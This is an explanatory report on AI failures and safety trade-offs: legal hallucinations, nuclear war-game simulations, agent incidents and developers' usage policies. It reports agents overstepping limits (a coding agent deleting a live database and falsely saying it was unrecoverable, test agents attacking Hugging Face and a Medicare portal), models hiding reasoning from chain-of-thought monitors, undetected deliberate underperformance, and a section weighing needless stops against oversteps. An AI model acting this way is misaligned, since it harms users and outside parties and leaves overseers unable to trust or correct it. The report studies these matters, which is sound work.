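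His explanation is plausible, particularly because lawyers were using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings increased while the number of cases fell, the error rate per filing fell even faster. But lawyers may also have become more careful about checking, and we can't tell from the database how much of the decline came from this and how much from better models.

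The count also can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. The true number of errors is certainly higher than the count. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed and that courts don't mention all the ones they notice. Most decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Most of the known cases involve people representing themselves, Hicks writes, and they are less able than lawyers to spot a false citation.

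Error rates for specialised legal research tools would be more useful to a law firm, but the available figures are old. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites rates of 17 to 33 per cent from a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues. The tools in that study look up real documents before answering, which reduces invented material but doesn't eliminate it. No comparable measurement of the 2026 versions seems to have been published. Charlotin's data suggest that specialised tools are more reliable than general chatbots but still make errors, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

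The same article describes a case from May 2026 in which errors survived even after someone noticed a problem. A law clerk in Louisiana found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, though he granted part of the motion.

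Misrepresented decisions are harder to catch than invented ones, because someone has to read the decision, not just check that it exists. Hicks also warns of arguments that hurt the client in ways that are easy to miss. A judge may never comment on such an argument, in which case it would not appear in Charlotin's database. Charlotin's figures are good evidence that invented citations are becoming less common, but weak evidence that AI's legal reasoning has become safe to rely on.

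### Simulated nuclear crises

Nobody can run a trial in which models command real forces, so researchers use simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 in total.

Each turn, the models assessed the situation and predicted what their opponent would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 or so possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents and miscommunication, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

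At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a simulated accident escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and strikes only 25 per cent of the time.

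GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

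Another experiment had much less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and how the scenario was worded, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models more often recommended either threatening or using them, from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

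GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap in results. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices by the two sides, and a game counted if it included at least one nuclear strike. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include one, which is only half the rate Payne observed. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, since his models had an opponent, a history of threats and a game to win, while Jensen and colleagues' models answered single multiple-choice questions.

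The answers in the second experiment were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others. The researchers used a setting that makes answers vary, and they had no human answers for comparison, so it's unclear whether experts would be more consistent. But an officer who asks only once would not know that asking again might produce a very different recommendation. Consistency isn't enough either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but recommended nuclear use most often.

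The wording of the question had a smaller effect than in Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option. This significantly increased nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Changing the country had a larger effect. Models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The researchers don't call this bias, because nuclear doctrines differ between countries and a good adviser would take those differences into account.

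Simulations like these can help people decide how to test military systems, because they can show that a behaviour is possible and that a model which seems restrained under some conditions may not be under others. But they can't show how often the behaviour would occur in a real crisis. Payne's states were fictional, his prompts described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and the rules rewarded winning. A model that treats such an exercise as a game to be won isn't necessarily making a mistake.

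Payne's games also had no human players, so they don't show that models are more warlike than people. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game about a US-China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

Real command also involves advisers, intelligence officers and political leaders who can question a recommendation. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic concern is that models will shape the analysis and options that reach those people. Neither experiment tested this, which would require real officers to work with a model, as members of the public did in the study by Bean and colleagues. The experiments also did not include the most capable models of late 2026.

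### Agents that damaged data or left their tests

The failures so far all produced words, which a person could still ignore. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone sees it.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin said that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it. He had told the agent not to make any changes without his permission. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company announced a stricter separation between development and live databases.

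The database belonged to the agent's own user, but in 2026 agents reached organisations that had nothing to do with their task. In June, agents being tested reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills.

METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored, which suggests that they were pursuing the goal their testers had set and treated another company's systems as a means to it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably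 responsible. It later paused part of its training for two weeks.

These incidents show that agents can overstep in serious ways, but not how often, since developers rarely publish how many tests ended without trouble. A test of hacking skill also gives agents far more reason to break into systems than an ordinary office task would, so the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of how likely a company's booking agent is to do the same. It is better evidence of how well developers can contain their own tests, which matters to anyone who relies on those tests to judge whether a model is ready.

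### Which failures have eased with newer models?

Confident error has probably eased the most. Invented citations are becoming less common in court even though more lawyers use AI, which fits the wider decline in hallucinations. But the errors that remain may be harder to spot. A search will expose an invented case, but recognizing a misread precedent or Replit's false statement about lost data takes relevant knowledge. Users who have seen a model be right many times may also be less inclined to check.

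There is little evidence on whether current models still fail when interacting with people. The best study used models from 2024, and better medical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem it found, because those models could already identify the relevant conditions in almost 95 per cent of cases. Newer models might ask patients better questions and communicate their conclusions more clearly. Another trial with members of the public could measure both. Until someone runs one, a health service shouldn't conclude from a model's high score on a medical exam that patients will get good advice. Such a trial would not show whether trained professionals are better at catching a model's errors.

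Systems from 2026 are still sensitive to framing. Playing down symptoms changed ChatGPT Health's advice, and a deadline greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction still caused problems for many agents. But most of the models in Jensen and colleagues' experiment did not respond significantly to the added sentences, so the weakness varies between models, and developers may be able to reduce it.

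Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents break the rules of routine customer-service tests much less often than older ones did. But the 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their authorised scope were more serious than the loss of a single customer's database, and GPT-6.1 Astra, the model whose release OpenAI delayed, still did not reliably stay within its scope.

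## What does it mean to say that safety trade-offs are not yet understood?

Altman's remark that "we don't yet understand the trade-offs required for safety" refers to cases where improving one thing that matters for safety makes another worse. For example, an agent that asks permission before every step will rarely overstep, but its user may start approving requests without reading them. Such a trade-off is unresolved if nobody yet knows how much of one good must be given up to gain more of the other, or what balance is acceptable. This problem differs from unreliability, where the developer at least knows what to improve.

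Someone who doesn't understand a trade-off could be missing the answer to any of four questions:

- Which goods conflict? A developer may not know until a new model gets better at one thing and worse at another.
- How much of one good do people have to give up to get more of the other?
- What balance between them is acceptable?
- Who may choose that balance?

Experiments can show which goals conflict and how much of one is lost by gaining more of another. The results can't settle what balance is acceptable or who has the right to choose it, but good measurements give people specific facts to argue about.

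Altman didn't say which answers OpenAI lacked. In December 2025 he had said that the company was good at measuring growing capabilities but needed "more nuanced understanding and measurement" of how people could abuse them, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Seeks Head of Preparedness as AI Risks Move Center Stage* (2025). That is a gap in the evidence, but the March post also touched on authority. According to the post, as quoted by Capacity, the government should make "the key decisions about society", with OpenAI having a voice. This doesn't settle who should decide when the government is also the customer.

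OpenAI chooses the safeguards for its own releases. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

### Staying within scope against giving up too easily

OpenAI gave a more specific example in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task hits an obstacle. A lazy agent leaves a task unfinished or takes an easy shortcut. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. But it sometimes continued without asking the user, and turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe, according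 to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

These goods conflict because an agent that meets an obstacle, such as a denied login, often can't tell whether its user would want it to find another way. Suppose the agent estimates the chance that a workaround is permitted, and uses the workaround without asking only if that chance is above a threshold. The table gives invented results for 1,000 obstacles, with the workaround permitted in 900 cases and forbidden in 100.

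| Agent goes ahead if it is at least this sure | Needless stops (out of 900) | Oversteps (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 18 (2 per cent) | 30 (30 per cent) |
| 80 per cent | 90 (10 per cent) | 10 (10 per cent) |
| 95 per cent | 225 (25 per cent) | 1 (1 per cent) |

Raising the threshold reduces overstepping but increases needless stops. The best setting depends on how much worse an overstep is than a needless stop. If an overstep is twice as bad, the 50 per cent threshold results in the least total harm. If it is ten times as bad, the best threshold is 80 per cent, and if it is twenty times as bad, the best is 95 per cent.

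A developer can measure the numbers in the table, but how to weigh them is a value judgement that depends on whose harm counts. Users gain from a persistent agent, but if it oversteps, the harm may fall on others, such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

Changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. An agent better at judging what its user permits could make fewer errors of both kinds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the version released before GPT-6.1, provides some evidence of this. In one test, agents ran into barriers such as access errors during office work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19 per cent.

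An agent that gave up more easily would also score better on that test. Another test makes this explanation a little less likely. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent. Those successes are too few to say much about persistence, but they show that Astra didn't give up every time.

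Some overstepping is also easy to prevent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. The clearer instructions didn't restrict any of the work Astra was allowed to do.

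A developer can also set a higher threshold for actions that matter more. OpenAI says Astra makes sensible assumptions about routine matters if the user doesn't reply, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. In the institute's simulations, however, it often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

The press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra give no rates for laziness or overstepping, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was a better agent with too low a threshold for acting, which OpenAI could correct fairly easily, or had become worse at judging what users permit. OpenAI may not have known either, since Digital Trends reported that the company planned to investigate the cause.

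### Capability against monitorability

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitorability is how well people can follow this reasoning and use it to predict or explain the model's behaviour. In practice, another AI model usually does the monitoring, for example by looking for signs of cheating.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 ways to test monitorability. In some, researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. The basic score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it correctly passes. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, while a monitor that flags everything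 scores zero because it passes no innocent cases.

The researchers found that a small model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, using the small model required more computing power or meant accepting slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". This trade-off has been measured only roughly, because OpenAI trained each model only once and tested capability only in maths, science and coding.

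The study also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, had not noticeably reduced monitorability in two large training runs. OpenAI warned that much larger runs might reduce it. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but less monitorable. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so undetected.

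According to the system card, this control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI was fairly confident that it hadn't caused the change by directly grading the chain of thought, but it was still looking for the cause. Astra could also do much more without any written reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Nobody yet knows whether this loss is an unavoidable result of greater capability or a side effect that OpenAI can reverse in later training.

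OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests showed better alignment, and a model that misbehaves less needs less monitoring. But some of the evidence for better alignment came from reading the chain of thought. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. If Astra reveals less of its misbehavior in its chain of thought, some of that difference could be because the monitor missed more cases.

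The tests of actions, such as the planted shortcut, don't have this weakness, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that its low counts of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence in either direction.

The measures are still developing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses different ones: whether a person can follow the reasoning, and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. OpenAI has also had to correct its tests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an apparent drop in one score during training was a statistical artefact. The test had included wrong answers that looked deliberate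 only by chance, so in those cases there was no motive for the monitor to find. The researchers corrected the method and published most of the tests, and another developer has used some of them in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI wrote that if later models lost monitorability at a similar rate, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It did not set a level of monitorability below which it would stop releasing models. OpenAI does monitor Astra whenever customers use the model with tools, and has no current plans to offer a version with the reasoning switched off.

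### A hold over persuasion

In February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. It offered the underlying model in ChatGPT but not through its API, the interface that lets other companies build a model into their own software. OpenAI said it was still reconsidering how to assess persuasion risks, such as misleading messages tailored to individual readers. An API makes it easier to automate such messages, but it also lets companies build legitimate research tools.

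Two months later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limited the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A gradual change in public opinion isn't instantaneous, so it would qualify only if it were irremediable, which is very hard to show in advance.

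In June 2025 OpenAI released deep research models through the API, but it doesn't seem to have published any persuasion result that explained the change. The release may well have been reasonable, since a slow and expensive research tool is a poor way to mass-produce propaganda. But that was already true in February. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had learned something about the risk or had only started handling it under different rules.

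### Privacy, freedom and protection for teenagers

Altman was much more explicit in September 2025, when he wrote that protecting teenagers could conflict with users' privacy and with adults' freedom to use ChatGPT as they wish. He decided that safety would come first for teenagers. ChatGPT would estimate users' ages and treat users as under 18 if their age was uncertain. In some cases it might ask for identification, and he acknowledged that adults would lose some privacy as a result.

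OpenAI has since built much of this into its products. It added parental controls, and by August 2026 it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, according to Business Today. For users OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, the GPT-6 Astra card describes stricter limits on sexual content, dieting and body image, and dangerous challenges, as well as training against romantic role-play. Astra did better than Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for teenage users.

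Those tests measure whether the model follows the rules, not whether teenagers are safer or how much privacy users lose. Estimating age also has the same kind of trade-off as the threshold in the table, because identifying more teenagers means restricting more adults by mistake. Outsiders would need both error rates to judge that trade-off.

Altman wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a teenager who was thinking about suicide. This could save one teenager's life and endanger another whose parents are part of the problem. Better figures on how often each happens wouldn't end the disagreement, because people who accept the same figures may still disagree about the rule and about whether a company, a parent or a legislature should write it.

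### When ignorance is a reason to wait

Uncertainty alone doesn't show that a developer should delay a release. The case for delay is strongest when the release could cause irreversible harm and the delay can end at any time. Waiting then keeps both choices open and gives researchers time to find out which is better. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value."

Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and bringing 100 units of benefit over a year. Otherwise, it has a hidden flaw and would bring no benefit and cause 200 units of permanent harm. Releasing it now is worth 40 units on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200). If three months of testing would reveal any flaw, waiting loses a quarter of the benefit but avoids the harm, so it is worth 60 units on average (0.8 × 75).

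The result depends on how permanent the harm is and how much the tests reveal. If the developer could withdraw a flawed model after only 50 units of harm, releasing the model now would be worth 70, more than waiting. If the tests revealed nothing and the developer released the model after three months anyway, waiting would be worth only 20.

The argument for waiting holds only if the possible harm is serious and hard to reverse, developers can learn something that could change the decision, and the value of that knowledge outweighs the harm of the delay. OpenAI at least had a plan for learning when it paused in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while smaller runs produced "more evidence of alignment". But OpenAI could not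 have learned from more testing how much an overstep matters compared with a needless stop. That is a question of value, and a delay helps with such questions only if someone uses it to consult the people affected or to make a law.

Waiting can also cause harm, some of it irreversible. For example, a patient could die for lack of advice that an unreleased model could have given. Delay also costs money. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's stricter security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Delay can also keep developers from learning about failures that appear only in real use. Altman's March post described OpenAI's approach as "iterative deployment", in which the company learns and refines as it goes.

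Holding back a new model also leaves people using the old one. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-6 Astra until it understood the loss of monitorability, its customers would have kept using GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to get round barriers more than three times as often as Astra. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra did not have this drawback, since the model already on sale was better than GPT-6.1 at staying within scope. The argument for waiting was therefore stronger for GPT-6.1, even though OpenAI was unsure about the causes in both cases.

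### Can the phrase excuse any decision?

A developer could say that it doesn't understand the trade-offs whether it is withholding a model, releasing one "to learn", or signing a military contract. Altman said this while defending a contract he had already signed. OpenAI admitted to an unresolved trade-off in both of its Astra decisions, but the decisions went in opposite directions. Both may have been right, but the admission didn't determine either.

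Jain made the broader claim that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted by Rai, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). If every model involved a trade-off, that couldn't explain why OpenAI released one model and not another. The claim also doesn't hold for every new model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones.

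The objection succeeds against the bare phrase but not against a more detailed admission. Outsiders can check one if the developer names the goods in conflict, gives a measure for each, states the limit that follows, and says what would lift it. OpenAI's statements vary widely on these points:

| Statement | Goods named | Measure for each | Limit that follows | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
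| Altman's sentence of March 2026 | No | No | None specified | None |
| Scope against persistence | Yes | Scope rates published for GPT-6 Astra, but no rates reported for GPT-6.1 | Model not released | A "bar" with no figure |
| Capability against monitorability | Yes | Yes | Monitoring, but no minimum score | None |
| Persuasion | Risk named, benefit only implied | Under review | No API access | End of a review, with no required result |
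| Protection of teenagers | Yes | Only for the model's compliance with the rules | Stricter rules for users thought to be under 18 | Proof of age for individuals, none for the policy |

The last column is the weakest. OpenAI could fill it in for GPT-6.1 Astra without revealing anything sensitive, by publishing the highest rates of overstepping and needless stopping that it would accept on a fixed set of tasks. Critics could then say that the rates were too high or the tasks too easy. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that a private company shouldn't be making this decision at all. Publishing the rates wouldn't address that objection, but it would at least show a regulator what OpenAI had decided.

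## How do developers turn these admissions into rules for customers?

Developers sell most of their models despite the problems they admit to, and they set conditions mainly through usage policies, which are contractually binding. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, include the company's usage policy, so a customer who breaks the policy breaks the contract and can lose access to Claude.

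OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their policies in October 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of version | In force from 20 November 2026 | In force from 12 November 2026 | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
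| High-stakes areas | Twelve, including credit, medicine, law, housing, migration and critical infrastructure | Eleven for advice and decisions, including credit, medicine, law, housing and employment, plus six kinds of physical action | Seven examples: employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare |
| Examples of bans | Weapons development, political campaigning, real-money gambling | Weapons development, decisions in criminal justice, tracking people without consent | Tracking people without consent |
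| Allowed on conditions | High-stakes actions, with human review; police and national security work, with OpenAI's approval | Advice and decisions, with qualified review and disclosure; physical actions, with a person who can stop the machine | Automated decisions that harm people's rights, with human supervision |
| Who must meet the conditions | The customer, with a licensed professional where a tool gives advice that requires a licence | The customer, through a qualified person who remains responsible | The customer |

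The policies differ most on policing. OpenAI treats law enforcement as a sensitive area where customers may use its models only with the company's approval and human review. Anthropic bans customers from using Claude even to suggest whom to investigate, arrest or sentence. OpenAI can also make exceptions for approved partners, Anthropic for some government customers, and Google where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

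None of the three developers gives an error rate at which it would drop the requirement for a human check.

### OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions

OpenAI prohibits the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". An action is high-stakes if it materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. The areas are:

- critical infrastructure
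- education
- housing
- employment
- financial activities and credit
- insurance
- legal matters
- medical matters
- essential government services
- safety components of products
- national security, intelligence and law enforcement
- migration

The words "such as" come before the list, so a use outside these areas could still count.

OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) had a similar list but referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new version also covers transactions, submissions and "other steps", which matters for agents. An agent that fills in a visa application and sends it to the government doesn't decide who gets a visa, but a mistake on the form could lead to a refusal. Under the new wording, a person has to check the form before the agent sends it.

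OpenAI does not define human review. It doesn't specify what the reviewer must know, how long they should spend, or whether they must be able to overrule the model.

### The "ban" on legal and medical advice

In late October 2025, many people came to believe that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. *OpenAI Curbs Chatgpt’s Role as a Consultant*, by Rahimi, ran under a headline that used the word "bans" and reported that OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from giving advice that requires a licence unless a professional was involved.

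The clause behind these reports prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. It restricted what customers may do with the model, but the reports treated it as a description of what the model would do. The law firm Baker Donelson told its clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools would work as before and that people could still ask them for legal, medical and financial advice. In *OpenAI Amends Usage Policies To Include Human Review Requirement for Legal Advice*, Yona asked ChatGPT for a contract between a writer and an agent. ChatGPT wrote one and recommended consulting a legal professional.

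Much of the supposed change was not new either. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October 2025 already contained the human-review rule, almost four weeks before the update that, according to Yona's title, added it. OpenAI's earlier rules for companies building on its models had also restricted tailored legal, medical and financial advice. According to OpenAI's changelog, the October update created a single set of policies for all its products.

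OpenAI was partly responsible for the confusion, because once the clause applied to everyone, a tenant asking ChatGPT about her own lease seemed to need to involve a lawyer. The 2026 version fixes this by restricting only people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others. It also forbids them to suggest that the AI holds professional credentials.

### Anthropic's conditions for high-risk uses

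Anthropic introduced its high-risk requirements in 2024, explaining in *Updating our Usage Policy* that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. A year later, its *Usage policy update* limited the requirements to consumer-facing uses, excluding dealings between businesses. The 2026 version removes that limit and applies to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, even if only a bank's own staff see what Claude wrote.

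Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new versions of Anthropic's high-risk rules. The new version replaces seven broad categories with 11 more specific areas and drops automatically generated content for publication, such as news articles. The high-risk rules therefore no longer require human review and disclosure from publishers who use Claude to write for the public.

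For the remaining areas, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs enough training or experience to judge the output, a licence if the work legally requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. The customer must also clearly tell the person affected that AI was involved, but doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic.

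General information is exempt, so a company may use Claude to explain what eviction law says without involving a lawyer. The company must involve one if Claude tells a particular tenant how to respond to an eviction notice. Claude may also help a patient understand a diagnosis a doctor has already given, as long as it doesn't add a new one.

Some decisions that wholly favour the individual are also exempt from human review. Where the law allows it, an insurer may let Claude approve and pay a claim, and a public agency may let it grant a benefit. Paying only part of the claim would still require review. The insurer that chose to automate bears the loss from a mistaken payment, whereas a mistaken refusal hurts someone who had no say in that choice. Loans are not exempt, perhaps because a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it.

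The rules for physical actions are new. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work over the past year. If Claude controls a machine that could injure someone, and no person approves each action, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. Limits on speed, force, dose and the like must come from the machine itself or a separate controller, so that they hold even if Claude gives a dangerous command and nobody notices. Household devices are exempt if the worst they can cause is discomfort or inconvenience.

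### Limits built into products

Anthropic enforces some limits automatically, using safeguards that block certain outputs in real time whether or not the customer has read the policy. It tells customers that a block doesn't by itself mean they broke a rule. A security researcher and a criminal may ask for the same attack code, so filtering by content alone will either stop both or let both through. Anthropic therefore lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards through two schemes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, each with its own eligibility criteria.

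AI agents need other limits because they take actions for users. ChatGPT agent operates websites for its user, and OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* prohibits automated decisions in sensitive fields, such as migration and law enforcement, without human involvement. When OpenAI launched the agent in July 2025, it had trained the agent to ask permission before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. Users had to watch it perform some tasks, such as sending emails. The following month, Anthropic began testing a similar agent, Claude for Chrome, which asked permission before making purchases, publishing content or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked it from several categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated content.

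These limits don't fully match the written policies. Anthropic allows Claude to help decide on loans if a qualified person reviews its work, yet its browser agent could not open banking sites at launch. The browser agent posed a different risk because web pages expose it to prompt injection. Requiring confirmation before a purchase protects the buyer's money but doesn't protect other people whom the agent's actions might affect.

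### A lender that wants to automate loans

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid a lender from having a model decide all its loan applications, and neither makes an exception for approvals. OpenAI lists credit among its sensitive areas, and Anthropic's list covers approving or refusing a loan, setting its amount or interest rate, and producing a credit score for such decisions.

The lender may let the model recommend a decision for a loan officer to review. OpenAI's policy might allow one officer to approve all 2,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day, at about 14 seconds each. Fourteen seconds would hardly allow the meaningful review that Anthropic requires. If a proper review takes six minutes, the lender needs 25 officers to do 200 hours of review a day. Anthropic would also require the lender to tell applicants that it used AI. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't require this for loans, although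 the law may.

To save on staff, the lender could have the model only copy figures from payslips and apply a fixed formula to them. Anthropic exempts fixed rules if the model exercises no judgement about the individual, so this system might not need an officer. But the model could misread a monthly income of $2,400 as $24,000, and the formula would then approve a loan the applicant can't afford. OpenAI has no exemption for fixed rules, so a person would have to review the decision.

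The lender might also want to score applicants on their social media posts. OpenAI prohibits evaluating people on their social behaviour or personal traits. Anthropic prohibits scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent", which suggests that a lender could do it after telling applicants.

If a loan officer accepts an AI model's bad recommendation and the lender wrongly refuses a loan, Anthropic's policy makes the officer responsible for the decision. OpenAI holds its customer accountable for misuse but doesn't name a responsible individual. The applicant isn't a party to either contract, so neither policy gives her a right to compensation or even to an explanation. She depends on the law for those. US lenders, for example, must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever software they use, and the EU's AI Act will add further duties.

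Many lenders would buy a finished product from a software company rather than build one, and the AI developer's policies would then apply to both firms. Marks & Clerk, a law firm, warns in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a company offering a chatbot built on Claude may be exposed to the behaviour of its own users, and suggests checking whether the company's terms of use deal with this. Each seller therefore has a reason to pass the obligations on to its buyer.

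### What a developer can see

Developers can detect some kinds of misuse well. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) describes a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, apparently to train another model on it. The campaign began slowly on 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 accounts, and by 28 July it had shut down a related group of more than 15,000 users.

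That campaign left a pattern in its requests, but a lender that skips human review does not, because its requests look the same whether or not an officer studies each recommendation. The developer also can't see whether the officer is qualified or whether applicants learned that AI was involved. The most important conditions in the high-risk rules are therefore the hardest for a developer to check from its own records.

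Under the State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026), suppliers that process certain sensitive data must accept zero data retention, meaning they don't store or log requests and answers after a session ends. A supplier may still filter requests as they arrive, but it can't go back later to look for misuse. This is good for the people whose data Oregon holds, but it makes the developer's rules harder to enforce.

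When customers reach a model through a cloud company that runs it on its own systems, the developer may never see the conversations. Some intermediaries also pass on requests from many customers at once. OpenAI now requires prior approval for services that give others direct access to its models, but not for companies that only use a model to power features of their own products.

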